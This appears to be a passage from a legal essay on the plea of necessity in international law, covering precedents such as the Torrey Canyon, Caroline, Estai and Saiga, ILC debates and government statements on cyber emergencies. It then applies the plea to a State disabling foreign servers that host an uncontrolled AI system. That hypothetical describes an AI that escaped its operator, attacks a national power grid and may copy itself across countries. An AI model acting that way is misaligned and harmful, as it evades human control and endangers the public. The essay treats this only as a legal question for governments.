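The ICJ's brief treatment in 1997 is understandable, because Hungary and Slovakia both relied on the ILC's draft as a suitable statement of the rule and the judges heard no argument against it. But the parties' agreement is also evidence in the ILC's favour. Slovakia had a strong reason to deny that the plea existed, since Hungary was raising it against Slovakia, yet it accepted the rule and won on the facts.

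Two years later, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided a case closer to the four incidents, because it involved the arrest of a foreign ship. The M/V Saiga, a tanker flying the flag of St Vincent and the Grenadines, sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea arrested it in 1997 for breaking customs law that Guinea applied well beyond its territorial sea. Guinea argued, among other things, that untaxed fuel sales were costing a poor country badly needed revenue.

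In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), the tribunal considered whether necessity could excuse Guinea for applying its customs law in waters where it had no right to do so. It used the conditions the ICJ had set out in 1997 and found no evidence that an essential interest of Guinea was in grave and imminent peril. It added that even if the tax revenue was essential, Guinea could have protected it without extending its customs law to those waters.

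The Saiga is therefore a better precedent than the Estai on whether a State may plead necessity for seizing a working ship. The ICJ did not decide that question in the Estai case, whereas the Saiga tribunal treated the plea as available and rejected it for lack of proof. A State facing a real disaster would have a stronger case than Guinea, whose interest was mainly financial, but it would still have to show that it had no other way to prevent the disaster.

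In its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank, the ICJ considered whether necessity could excuse the construction. It was not convinced that the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel's interests. As in 1997, it treated the rule as custom without examining State practice.

Tribunals that heard claims by foreign investors after Argentina's financial collapse also assumed that Article 25 stated the law. The tribunals in *CMS* (2005) and *Sempra* (2007) rejected Argentina's defence of necessity, but the tribunal in *LG&E* (2006) accepted it for part of the crisis. Sloane observes that no tribunal had upheld the plea on economic grounds before these cases. Argentina's reliance on the plea is some evidence that its government accepted the rule. But the claimants were companies, so the awards are little evidence of whether other States accept necessity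 when it is invoked against them.

Earlier tribunals had been more sceptical. In 1990 arbitrators ruled on a dispute between France and New Zealand over two French agents who had helped to sink the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior. They said that the ILC's draft "allegedly" authorised unlawful action and called the draft controversial. In 1991 another tribunal, in a case between a Libyan company and Burundi, declined to say whether the ILC should have codified the plea of necessity. The change of attitude after the ICJ's 1997 judgment probably owed more to the ICJ's authority than to any new evidence of what States did.

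#### Can use turn a proposal into law?

The best reply to Sloane is that a rule's status can change over time, whatever its origin. If governments plead necessity in the terms of Article 25, and their opponents answer in the same terms, the rule gains support it may have lacked in 2001. Paddeu and Tams describe a similar process for the Articles as a whole. The ILC's text is not binding, but lawyers and judges have consolidated it by using it, and its categories now shape how they think about State responsibility.

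The general success of the Articles is weak evidence that Article 25, the provision on necessity, is established law. Paddeu and Tams find that since 2001 the ICJ has cited the Articles in 13 of the 38 decisions in which issues of responsibility arose. They list the provisions that the Court cited in five judgments on the merits, and Article 25 is not among them, though necessity may not have mattered in those cases. Sloane repeats a warning from the American scholar David Caron that, because the Articles look like a treaty, judges may apply them word for word without checking whether each rule has enough support.

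Other scholars disagree about how far the article reflects custom. Sarah Heathcote, whose 2010 study Sloane cites, thinks Article 25 codifies custom except for its reference to the interests of the international community as a whole. But Ian Brownlie, a leading British international lawyer, doubted that the law contained an "omnibus" defence of necessity.

Lawyers who find the evidence of custom too weak sometimes turn to "general principles of law", which the ICJ may also apply and which often come from national legal systems. Bin Cheng included necessity among them in a 1953 book, but his version again required a threat to the State's existence. Sloane adds that national systems do not agree on what the defence does. Some treat the act as justified, while others still regard it as wrong but excuse the person who did it. In 1884 an English court rejected the defence altogether in the case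 of two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a boy to survive. National law therefore gives stronger support to the general idea that emergencies matter than to the precise conditions of Article 25.

### What ILC members and governments said in 1980

The ILC was aware of many of these doubts from the beginning. Its chairman in 1980, Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, noticed that most of the authorities in Ago's report described necessity as part of the law without basing a decision on it. He also wondered whether necessity was a fact that a tribunal could examine or just a government's "state of mind". He suggested adding a standard of reasonableness.

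Nikolai Ushakov of the Soviet Union proposed treating necessity only as an extenuating circumstance, which would reduce a State's responsibility but leave its act wrongful. S. P. Jagota of India thought the conditions were so numerous that they might never all occur together. Ago replied that there were not that many and that they were there to prevent abuse. Robert Quentin-Baxter of New Zealand strongly opposed dropping the article, partly because he wanted governments to give their views on it. The doubters were mostly willing to let the draft go forward, and Pinto agreed to send it to the drafting committee.

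ILC members speak as experts, not as representatives of their governments. The governments gave their own views that November in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. In the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1980), the American delegate said the ILC had been right to include necessity, for the reasons given in its commentary. He also thought judicial settlement was essential, because the acting State could not be the only judge of its own emergency.

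Sir Ian Sinclair, for Britain, found the substance of the article generally acceptable. But he said that in several of the ILC's examples the circumstances had not justified what the State did, and that the cases on unpaid debts showed, at most, that a State could suspend its obligation while the emergency lasted. Sloane later made much the same objection, arguing that necessity in the older authorities delayed or excused performance but did not make the act lawful, and that the State usually had to pay afterwards.

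Sinclair did not mention the Torrey Canyon, although the ILC had just cited the British bombing as a case of necessity. If he had said the ILC was right, Britain would have made the legal claim that its ministers failed to make in 1967, though thirteen years late.

Three days later other governments were more divided, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 56th Meeting* (1980):

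- Kenya accepted the article as balanced.
- Trinidad and Tobago complained that the conditions were so strict that hardly any State could meet them. It thought that the ILC had paid too much attention to physical damage, as in the Torrey Canyon case, and too little to the debts of developing countries.
- Thailand warned that lawyers trained in the common law might find the article difficult, because they were used to necessity excusing a wrongdoer without justifying the wrong.
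- The Ukrainian Soviet Socialist Republic agreed that the law should take extreme necessity into account, but it feared abuse and doubted whether the article was needed.

None of these six governments denied that international law contained such a plea. This helps the ILC's case, because the governments had been asked about the principle directly and could have rejected it without losing anything. In some ways it is better evidence than the incidents, where governments had ships, money and alliances to think about. But the delegates were commenting on a draft, and those who called it acceptable may have meant only that it would make a good rule. The American statement comes closest to endorsing the plea as existing law, since the ILC's commentary had argued from past practice.

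### How strong each incident is as evidence

An incident is good evidence of a legal rule if the acting State claimed that the law allowed or excused its act, the affected State answered that claim with legal arguments, and a court or arbitrator then ruled on it. The four incidents meet these conditions to varying degrees.

| Incident | Did the acting State make a legal claim? | Did the affected State answer it as law? | Did anyone rule on it? |
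|---|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | No | No, Liberia stayed silent | No |
| Russia's sealing decree, 1893 | Partly, in mixed terms | Partly, Britain waived its objection in return for terms | No, the award of 1902 concerned earlier captures |
| Estai, 1995 | Yes, but not necessity | Yes, Spain rejected Canada's authority | No, the ICJ lacked jurisdiction |
| Caroline, 1837 | Yes, a "necessity of self-defence" | Yes, the United States accepted the principle and disputed the facts | No |

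The Caroline incident is clearly the strongest evidence for the plea of necessity. Russia's decree comes next, because Russia explained why an emergency entitled it to depart from the normal rule, although Britain avoided giving a legal answer. The Torrey Canyon incident at least shows that governments will tolerate the destruction of a dangerous wreck. The seizure of the Estai is the weakest evidence, because it drew an immediate protest.

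The acts that are easier to defend on their facts have generally produced less legal argument. Britain had a good case for bombing the Torrey Canyon, a broken tanker, and a poor one for burning the Caroline, a steamboat at an American wharf, yet the Caroline raid produced far more legal argument. Governments tend to set out their legal position when somebody protests, so the written record contains many doubtful acts and few obviously reasonable ones. For example, firefighters may have crossed borders many times without any foreign ministry writing a note about it.

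The lack of clear precedents may partly reflect a lack of disputes, which supports the ILC's position. But an emergency that nobody wrote about cannot show what governments believed the law to be. The ILC therefore depends heavily on the Caroline, which many lawyers regard as a case of self-defence. If they are right, none of the four incidents contains a clear plea of necessity that the affected State accepted in principle.

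## What the incidents support when the dangerous object is a foreign server

A State may one day want to disable servers in another country because they host a dangerous AI system, such as one that nobody controls any longer and that keeps attacking the State's electricity grid. None of the four incidents involved computers, so the State would have to argue that its situation resembles one of them in the ways that matter for the plea of necessity.

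| | Torrey Canyon | Russian Fur Seals | Estai | Caroline | Server hosting a dangerous AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the object itself the danger? | Yes, because of its oil | No, the danger was the hunting | No, the danger was the fishing | Partly, it supplied the rebels | Partly, the danger is the software it runs |
| Did it lie on foreign territory? | No | No | No | Yes | Usually |
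| Did the owner object? | Not at the time | Yes, over the earlier captures | Yes, and sued | Yes, and sued an alleged raider | Depends on the case |
| Could the flag State or territorial State act in time? | Probably not | Yes, Britain agreed to a ban within months | Yes, Spain could have told its ships to stop | Doubtful | Often, if it answers quickly |
| Could the acting State undo the damage to the property? | No | Yes, by releasing a captured ship | Mostly, it returned the ship | No | Yes after a simple shutdown, no after a strike |
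| Could the danger move or copy itself? | The oil could drift | Other ships could take over | Other ships could take over | Another boat could take over | Possibly, to servers in other countries |

The danger lies inside the server itself, which was the main feature of the Torrey Canyon, and the server is in another State's territory, as the Caroline was. But a server becomes harmless once the dangerous program stops, whereas Britain could not make the oil harmless without burning the ship. If the acting State can stop the program, necessity does not excuse wrecking the machine, because the plea covers only what is strictly needed. The State could suspend the AI system, leave the data in place and let the owner restart the machine later. It would be easier to show that this was strictly needed than to show the same for the action taken in any of the four incidents.

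The biggest difference from these incidents is that an AI system can copy itself. The Torrey Canyon's oil could drift to France, but there was only one wreck. If an AI system has already copied itself to a second country, shutting down the first server may not avert the peril, in which case it cannot be the only way to do so. The acting State would have to reach every copy that matters, and it would need a defence against each host State.

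A similar problem arises in economic crises. As Lahmann explains in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (2023), the scholars Paddeu and Waibel criticised tribunals for examining Argentina's emergency measures one at a time. A government in such a crisis needs a package of measures, and no single measure in it will look like the only way to respond. Lahmann thinks this criticism matters less for computer emergencies, because they usually have one source that experts can identify, at least in principle. An AI system with copies in six countries would not fit that assumption. The acting State could reasonably ask a court to judge the six shutdowns together, but a host State could still reply that the operation was pointless if a seventh copy survived.

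### From the high seas to another State's territory

Three of the four incidents took place at sea, while servers are usually on land. Acting against a foreign server therefore usually infringes the host State's territorial sovereignty, which makes necessity harder to plead. The acting State will also find it harder to show that it had no alternative, because the host State has police, courts and control over the electricity supply. Liberia had no practical means of dealing with a tanker off Cornwall, but a host State can usually send somebody to a data centre to have the server switched off.

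The Caroline is the only one of the four incidents that took place on foreign territory, and it is a doubtful precedent because the raid had an obvious alternative and many lawyers treat it as self-defence. But in 1980, after discussing the Torrey Canyon, the International Law Commission wrote that a State could still plead necessity in ecological emergencies that no treaty covered. The State might act on the high seas, in outer space or, as "even this is not ruled out", in an area under another State's sovereignty.

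The ILC gave the example of a forest fire across the border that the neighbour's own crews cannot put out in time, and added that one could well imagine similar cases.

A dangerous server could be one of them. In both cases, a danger threatens to spread from the territory of a State that has done nothing wrong, and a foreign team goes in briefly to stop it without fighting anyone. The fire example also does not depend on who owns the trees or started the fire.

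But the example is weak authority by itself. The ILC invented it, so there was no real border crossing for a neighbour to accept or protest. It shows how the ILC understood its rule, but not that States had accepted it. The passage concerned only a "vital ecological interest", but the article covers any essential interest, so extending the example to a power grid is not a large step. The ILC did not repeat the example in its 2001 commentary on Article 25, perhaps only because that commentary is shorter, but a lawyer for the host State would certainly point out the omission.

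A more serious weakness is that almost any government would want the fire put out, because the firefighters are saving its trees as well as their own. But a host State may value the AI system, want to protect its data-centre industry or not believe that the system is dangerous. The example is most persuasive when the host State would want the same result and lacks only the time or skill to achieve it.

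According to the same commentary, the International Law Commission knew of only one case since the Second World War in which a State had pleaded necessity for entering foreign territory. This was Belgium's intervention in the Congo in 1960, and Belgium did not rely on necessity alone. Other governments in similar situations chose other defences. Israel claimed self-defence for its 1976 raid on Entebbe in Uganda, where hijackers were holding hostages. West Germany relied on Somalia's consent for its hostage rescue at Mogadishu in 1977, and Egypt relied on consent for a raid at Larnaca in Cyprus in 1978.

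The ILC thought these governments might have wanted to stress that the other State was not innocent, or might have doubted they could meet the strict conditions for necessity. It concluded that State practice did not help much in deciding whether necessity could excuse such incursions. A government that disables a foreign server will also be tempted to say that the host State was at fault or had agreed.

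### What governments have said about computer emergencies

Since 2019 several governments have said they could plead necessity in a computer emergency. *Plea of necessity*, a reference page from NATO's cyber defence research centre (CCDCOE), quotes eight of them.

In 2019 the Netherlands said that necessity could justify "deploying offensive cyber capabilities against another state". It counted the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. It said the damage does not have to be physical. The loss of virtually the entire internet or a severe shock to the financial markets might be enough, but an inconvenience would not. It also said that a State does not need to know exactly where the damage comes from or whether another State is responsible, which would help a State threatened by an AI system that nobody is directing.

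Germany said in 2021 that a State might resort to "active counter-operations" even when it could not justify them as self-defence or countermeasures. It said that protecting citizens from serious physical harm is always an essential interest, but that a State should not be too quick to call an interest essential. In Germany's view, the more important an interest is for the basic functioning of the State, the less grave the peril has to be. Germany also said that a State may act before it knows the full extent of the possible damage or who caused it, but should keep trying to find out.

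Norway's statement, also from 2021, comes closest to the case of a foreign server. Norway considered a wrongful cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country that did not launch it. It accepted that, under certain conditions, necessity can excuse the injured State for launching its own operation to "destroy or disrupt" the hostile one, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. That position goes further than anything governments said about the Torrey Canyon.

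The other statements are shorter or more cautious. France did not rule out the plea but said that its measures would remain peaceful and would not seriously harm a vital interest of the other State. Sweden expected necessity to be available only rarely. Switzerland said only that such exceptions might apply to cyber operations, and Japan referred to the conditions of Article 25. The Czech Republic, in the newest of the eight statements (February 2024), accepted the plea if the available evidence clearly established the peril and there was no other real way to deal with it. It agreed with the Netherlands that the damage need not be physical.

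More governments have since published positions, including Belgium in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press summary of an analysis by the lawyers Kasper and Veersalu. By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had issued their own positions, and a European Union declaration of November 2024 covered ten more. The summary lists a narrow plea of necessity among the responses the allies accept. However, Kasper and Veersalu warn that silence on an issue does not mean agreement, so one cannot conclude that all 27 governments have endorsed the plea.

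In 1980 Britain's delegate found the draft article on necessity broadly acceptable, but in 1998 Britain objected that the plea would be "open to very serious abuse" (quoted in Lahmann). Britain was commenting on the law of State responsibility as a whole, not on computers, but its objection applies easily to a plea that lets a State break into foreign networks.

None of the eight passages CCDCOE quotes mentions the Torrey Canyon, the fur seals, the Estai or the Caroline, although the page omits the footnotes to the Czech statement. Most rely on the wording or conditions of the ILC's Article 25, which suggests that the incidents now matter mainly through that article. A government that disabled a server would probably cite the article and the recent statements first and use the incidents as illustrations.

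The statements are stronger evidence than the forest-fire example because governments were describing what they believed they could lawfully do. But seven of the eight governments are European, and all eight spoke before any dispute. A government that accepts a broad rule when it imagines itself as the victim of an attack may still object when someone else breaks into a data centre in its territory.

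The governments were also thinking mainly of hostile operations by people or States. Norway's example involves an internationally wrongful operation, meaning one for which a State is responsible. An AI system that has escaped from its operator might not fit this example, because there may be no State responsible for what it does. Still, Norway said that the peril could be "cyber in nature or not", and CCDCOE notes that a State can plead necessity without attributing the danger to another State. The statements could therefore fairly easily be read to cover an uncontrolled AI system, although the governments did not have one in mind.

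### The Tallinn Manual and the risk of abuse

In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an international group of experts set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations. It is not a treaty, but lawyers use it widely. According to Lahmann, a State can plead necessity in a cyber emergency under Rule 26 of the manual.

*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a critique of the Manual's approach to necessity, warns that the plea is especially open to abuse in cyber operations. Cyber incidents happen fast, have risen sharply in number and are hard to attribute, which has already increased the risk that a dispute between States will escalate. A government could use a doubtful emergency as a pretext for entering a rival's network, and the rival might respond before anyone had checked the facts.

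Necessity appeals to States partly because they can invoke it without the slow work of finding out who is responsible. In *“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* (2020), Lahmann argued that skipping this step also raises concerns for the rule of law. A countermeasure is lawful only against a State that has done wrong, so the acting State must be prepared to prove the wrong. Necessity allows it to act against an innocent State based on its own view of the danger. Evidence of the danger therefore matters more. If the danger came from an AI system, the acting State would need records of what the system had done to the State's networks, and preferably an assessment by experts outside its own security services.

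### When disabling a server counts as force

The law on the use of force also applies to cyber operations. ComplexDiscovery reports that NATO allies judge an operation by its effects rather than its means. An operation is a use of force if its consequences are comparable to those of a conventional attack, for example if it damages critical infrastructure or brings down an aircraft. Many allies would also consider severe economic harm.

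On this approach, stopping one program on one server would almost certainly not be force, but shutting down a whole data centre could be if hospitals or air traffic controllers depended on it and people died as a result. The acting State therefore has to find out what else runs on the machines before it does anything to them.

An operation with very small effects might not need the plea of necessity. Most NATO allies consider sovereignty a rule that a cyber operation can break. They would probably find no breach if the effects were negligible, but would probably find one if the operation caused physical damage, injury or death. They judge cases in between by scope, scale, impact and severity. Britain, with some support from the United States, regards sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a rule that a State can break. If Britain remotely switched off an abandoned server, it might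 therefore say that it had broken no obligation and did not need to plead necessity.

Necessity is most useful between these extremes, when an operation does enough harm to infringe sovereignty but not enough to count as force. Misjudging whether an operation counts as force could be dangerous. Most allies think that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, to which a State may respond in self-defence, but the United States treats any use of force as an armed attack. A host State that took the American view could respond with force to an operation that amounted to force.

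### What the acting State must try first

Lahmann explores the "only way" condition through a hypothetical attack on a Norwegian gas pipeline. The operators notice dangerous changes in pressure and expect the pipe to burst within hours. Specialists trace the commands to a server near Moscow, but they cannot tell who owns it. They think they could destroy it with malware. Norway would have to show that nothing else would save the pipeline, though it would not have to prove that Russia was behind the attack.

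If Norway can stop the attack by disconnecting part of its own network, repairing the software or switching to a backup, it must do so, even if this is expensive. It may consider interfering with a server abroad only when such measures fail. It should normally notify the State where the server stands first, unless there are strong signs that doing so would be useless or make things worse. A group of government experts at the UN recommended such notification in 2021, though not specifically for cases of necessity.

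For an AI system, the quickest alternative may be for the data-centre company to suspend the customer's account or cut off the power. If the company does so voluntarily, no State has to break any obligation. Cutting off payment for rented servers might also work, but probably not quickly enough in an emergency.

Lahmann suggests that States prepare an emergency plan that escalates from mild to intrusive measures. If a State has followed its plan openly, he would give it the benefit of the doubt even if investigators later find that a milder measure would have worked. This seems fair, because courts easily overestimate how clear the options were at the time. The 1969 Intervention Convention, with its duties to consult, act proportionately and report, would be a good model for the plan. But the benefit of the doubt should depend on the plan's quality, since a government could write one that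 reaches the intrusive measures very quickly.

A State that contributed to the emergency could also lose the plea of necessity. The Tallinn experts thought a State does not lose it merely by failing to protect its networks. Lahmann finds their reasons unclear. He points out that UN bodies have repeatedly called on States since 2004 to protect their critical computer systems, and he would take serious neglect into account. He also sees a case for requiring some fault, so that poor States are not penalised for lacking resources.

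This condition could make it harder for countries that build AI systems to plead necessity. If a government agency had developed the system and lost control of it, the agency's State would have contributed substantially to the danger and could hardly plead necessity against the host State. The position is less clear if a private company in the acting State developed the system. Merely allowing the company to operate would probably not defeat the plea, but ignoring specific warnings about the system might.

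A threatened State that lacks the skill to disable a server may ask an ally to do it. The law is unsettled on whether an ally that is not itself in danger can plead necessity, a question Lahmann examines. The ally's best argument is that Article 25 now also protects essential interests of the international community as a whole. That argument would be stronger if the AI system threatened many countries at once than if it were attacking a single country's grid.

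### One invented case in three versions

Suppose an AI system running on rented servers in a foreign data centre keeps breaking into the computers that control the acting State's electricity grid. Nobody is directing it. Engineers have disconnected and repaired what they can, but the attacks continue, and the engineers expect a long blackout across much of the country in three days. They have found no copies of the system elsewhere.

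#### Abandoned servers and a silent host State

In the first version, the company that rented the servers has gone out of business, and nobody at the data centre answers. The acting State asks the host State for help several times over two days and receives no reply. It then accesses the servers remotely and stops the AI system, without damaging the machines or touching other customers' data.

The closest incident is the Torrey Canyon bombing, which came after the attempt to save the ship had failed. In some respects the State acting against the server has a better case than Britain had, because it has asked the State whose rights it infringes and leaves the property intact. Necessity is its best justification, and the forest-fire example and Norway's statement help explain why it may act on foreign territory.

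A countermeasure would be harder to justify. According to ComplexDiscovery, most NATO allies think a State has a binding duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, but Britain and the United States do not think this duty is binding in cyberspace yet. Even if it is, the host State's silence does not prove that it knew about the danger, because the messages may have gone to an official who was on holiday.

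The host State would probably protest mildly or not at all. It might ask how the acting State got into the servers and what else it saw there. The data-centre company might claim compensation for the cost of checking its machines.

The analogy with the Torrey Canyon fails first because the server is on the host State's territory, whereas the wreck was not on Liberia's. Abandonment is also a weaker argument here, because although the customer has disappeared, the machines belong to the data-centre company, which has not given them up. The host State's silence before the operation is not consent. Other States can treat its silence afterwards as acquiescence only if the acting State has said what legal right it is claiming. Britain gave no legal argument in 1967, so Liberia's silence is weak evidence of acquiescence. A State that wants to set a clear precedent should publicly plead necessity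 and give its evidence.

The acting State should also leave the servers as soon as it can. The International Law Commission stresses that an obligation regains its full force when the emergency ends, so the State may not keep hidden access to the data centre for later use. Offering to pay for losses would strengthen its position. When Hungary pleaded necessity over the Danube dam, it accepted that it would still owe its partner compensation. The Commission pointed out that without the possibility of compensation, a State could shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent one.

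An older case also supports paying the private owner. Venezuela had granted a French company rights in territory that Colombia claimed, and later cancelled them to avoid a war with Colombia. The umpire of a claims commission set up in 1903 held that the cancellation was lawful in those circumstances but that the company was entitled to compensation, as the International Law Commission reported in 1980. The case does not show that a State may interfere with foreign servers, because Venezuela was dealing with rights that it had itself granted, but it is a sensible guide to who should bear the cost.

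#### An operator who objects and a host State that needs two days

In the second version, the operator is still in business and insists that the system is safe. The host State takes the warning seriously but says it needs two days to obtain a court order and send technicians to the data centre. The acting State disables the servers on the first night without waiting.

The Estai is the closest incident, because the owner was still using the ship and the flag State could have stopped it. The Russian sealing dispute is also similar, since Britain offered terms within a month of Russia's note. In both cases cooperation was a realistic alternative. It is even more realistic here, because the host State has promised to act a day before the expected blackout, so a plea of necessity would very probably fail.

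The acting State's best reply is that the engineers' estimate was uncertain and that a court order might have come late. These doubts might justify a smaller measure, such as blocking traffic from the servers to the grid until the technicians arrived, but not disabling the servers at once, unless there was evidence that the host State was unlikely to keep its promise. The acting State could have used the first day to send the host State its evidence and to prepare an operation in case the host State did not keep its promise.

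The answer would be different if the engineers had expected the blackout within twelve hours. Even a sincere offer from the host State would then come too late, and the case would look much more like the forest fire. The acting State would still have to choose the least harmful measure that would keep the grid running until the host State could take over.

The operator cannot veto the operation by objecting, nor would its consent have made the operation lawful, because the right that the acting State infringes belongs to the host State. But the operator's engineers know the system best, and if they can show that it is under control or that something else is causing the attacks, there may be no peril. An acting State that refused to look at their evidence would have trouble proving later that it had acted on the information reasonably available.

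The host State would probably protest strongly, much as Spain did in 1995. It would say that it had been willing to help and that the acting State had ignored the host State's courts. It might expel diplomats or restrict trade, and the operator would probably sue. Other governments might share the acting State's fear of the system and still dislike the precedent, as Britain and Ireland sympathised with Canada without necessarily accepting its legal claim.

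The Estai incident differs from a computer emergency in how quickly the harm would occur. A few more days of fishing would not have destroyed the halibut stock, but a few days can decide the outcome of a computer emergency. A State that acts against a foreign server can therefore reject the argument that it should have negotiated for weeks, as Canada could have done. However, if it has three days before the harm occurs, it cannot refuse to spend two of them negotiating.

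#### A physical strike

In the third version, the acting State cannot get into the servers remotely, and the host State has not answered. The acting State fires a missile at the data centre, destroying the servers and killing two night guards.

This resembles the Caroline, because armed forces destroy private property on the soil of a State at peace. The acting State would almost certainly claim self-defence, as a government in Britain's position would today. It would have to show that the attacks on its grid amounted to an armed attack. A long national blackout might be serious enough, but someone must also have carried out the attack. The rebels on Navy Island were armed people with a political aim, whereas nobody is directing the AI system. If the host State had secretly launched the system against the grid, the self-defence argument would be much stronger, but the host State would no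 longer be innocent.

Necessity would be a poor substitute, because a missile strike is plainly a use of force and the UN Charter's ban on force would apply. The ILC left open whether a plea of necessity could overcome that ban even for a limited incursion. The forest-fire example does not help either, because the firefighters did not use armed force.

The facts would also make necessity hard to prove. The acting State would have to explain why it could not cut the data centre's internet connection, persuade the power company to switch off the supply or ask the UN Security Council to authorise action. The Council might not have agreed within three days, but a State that did not ask would struggle to show that a missile was the only way. The strike would also destroy the data of every other customer in the building.

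The host State would probably call the strike an armed attack, take the dispute to the Security Council and claim a right to respond in self-defence. Many governments that had kept quiet about the remote shutdown in the first version would probably protest against the missile strike, because they have data centres of their own and would not want such strikes to become an accepted remedy.

The main weakness of the Caroline comparison is that the law has changed. A State that invoked Webster's test today would have trouble meeting it, and the Charter has since restricted the kind of act the State would be defending.
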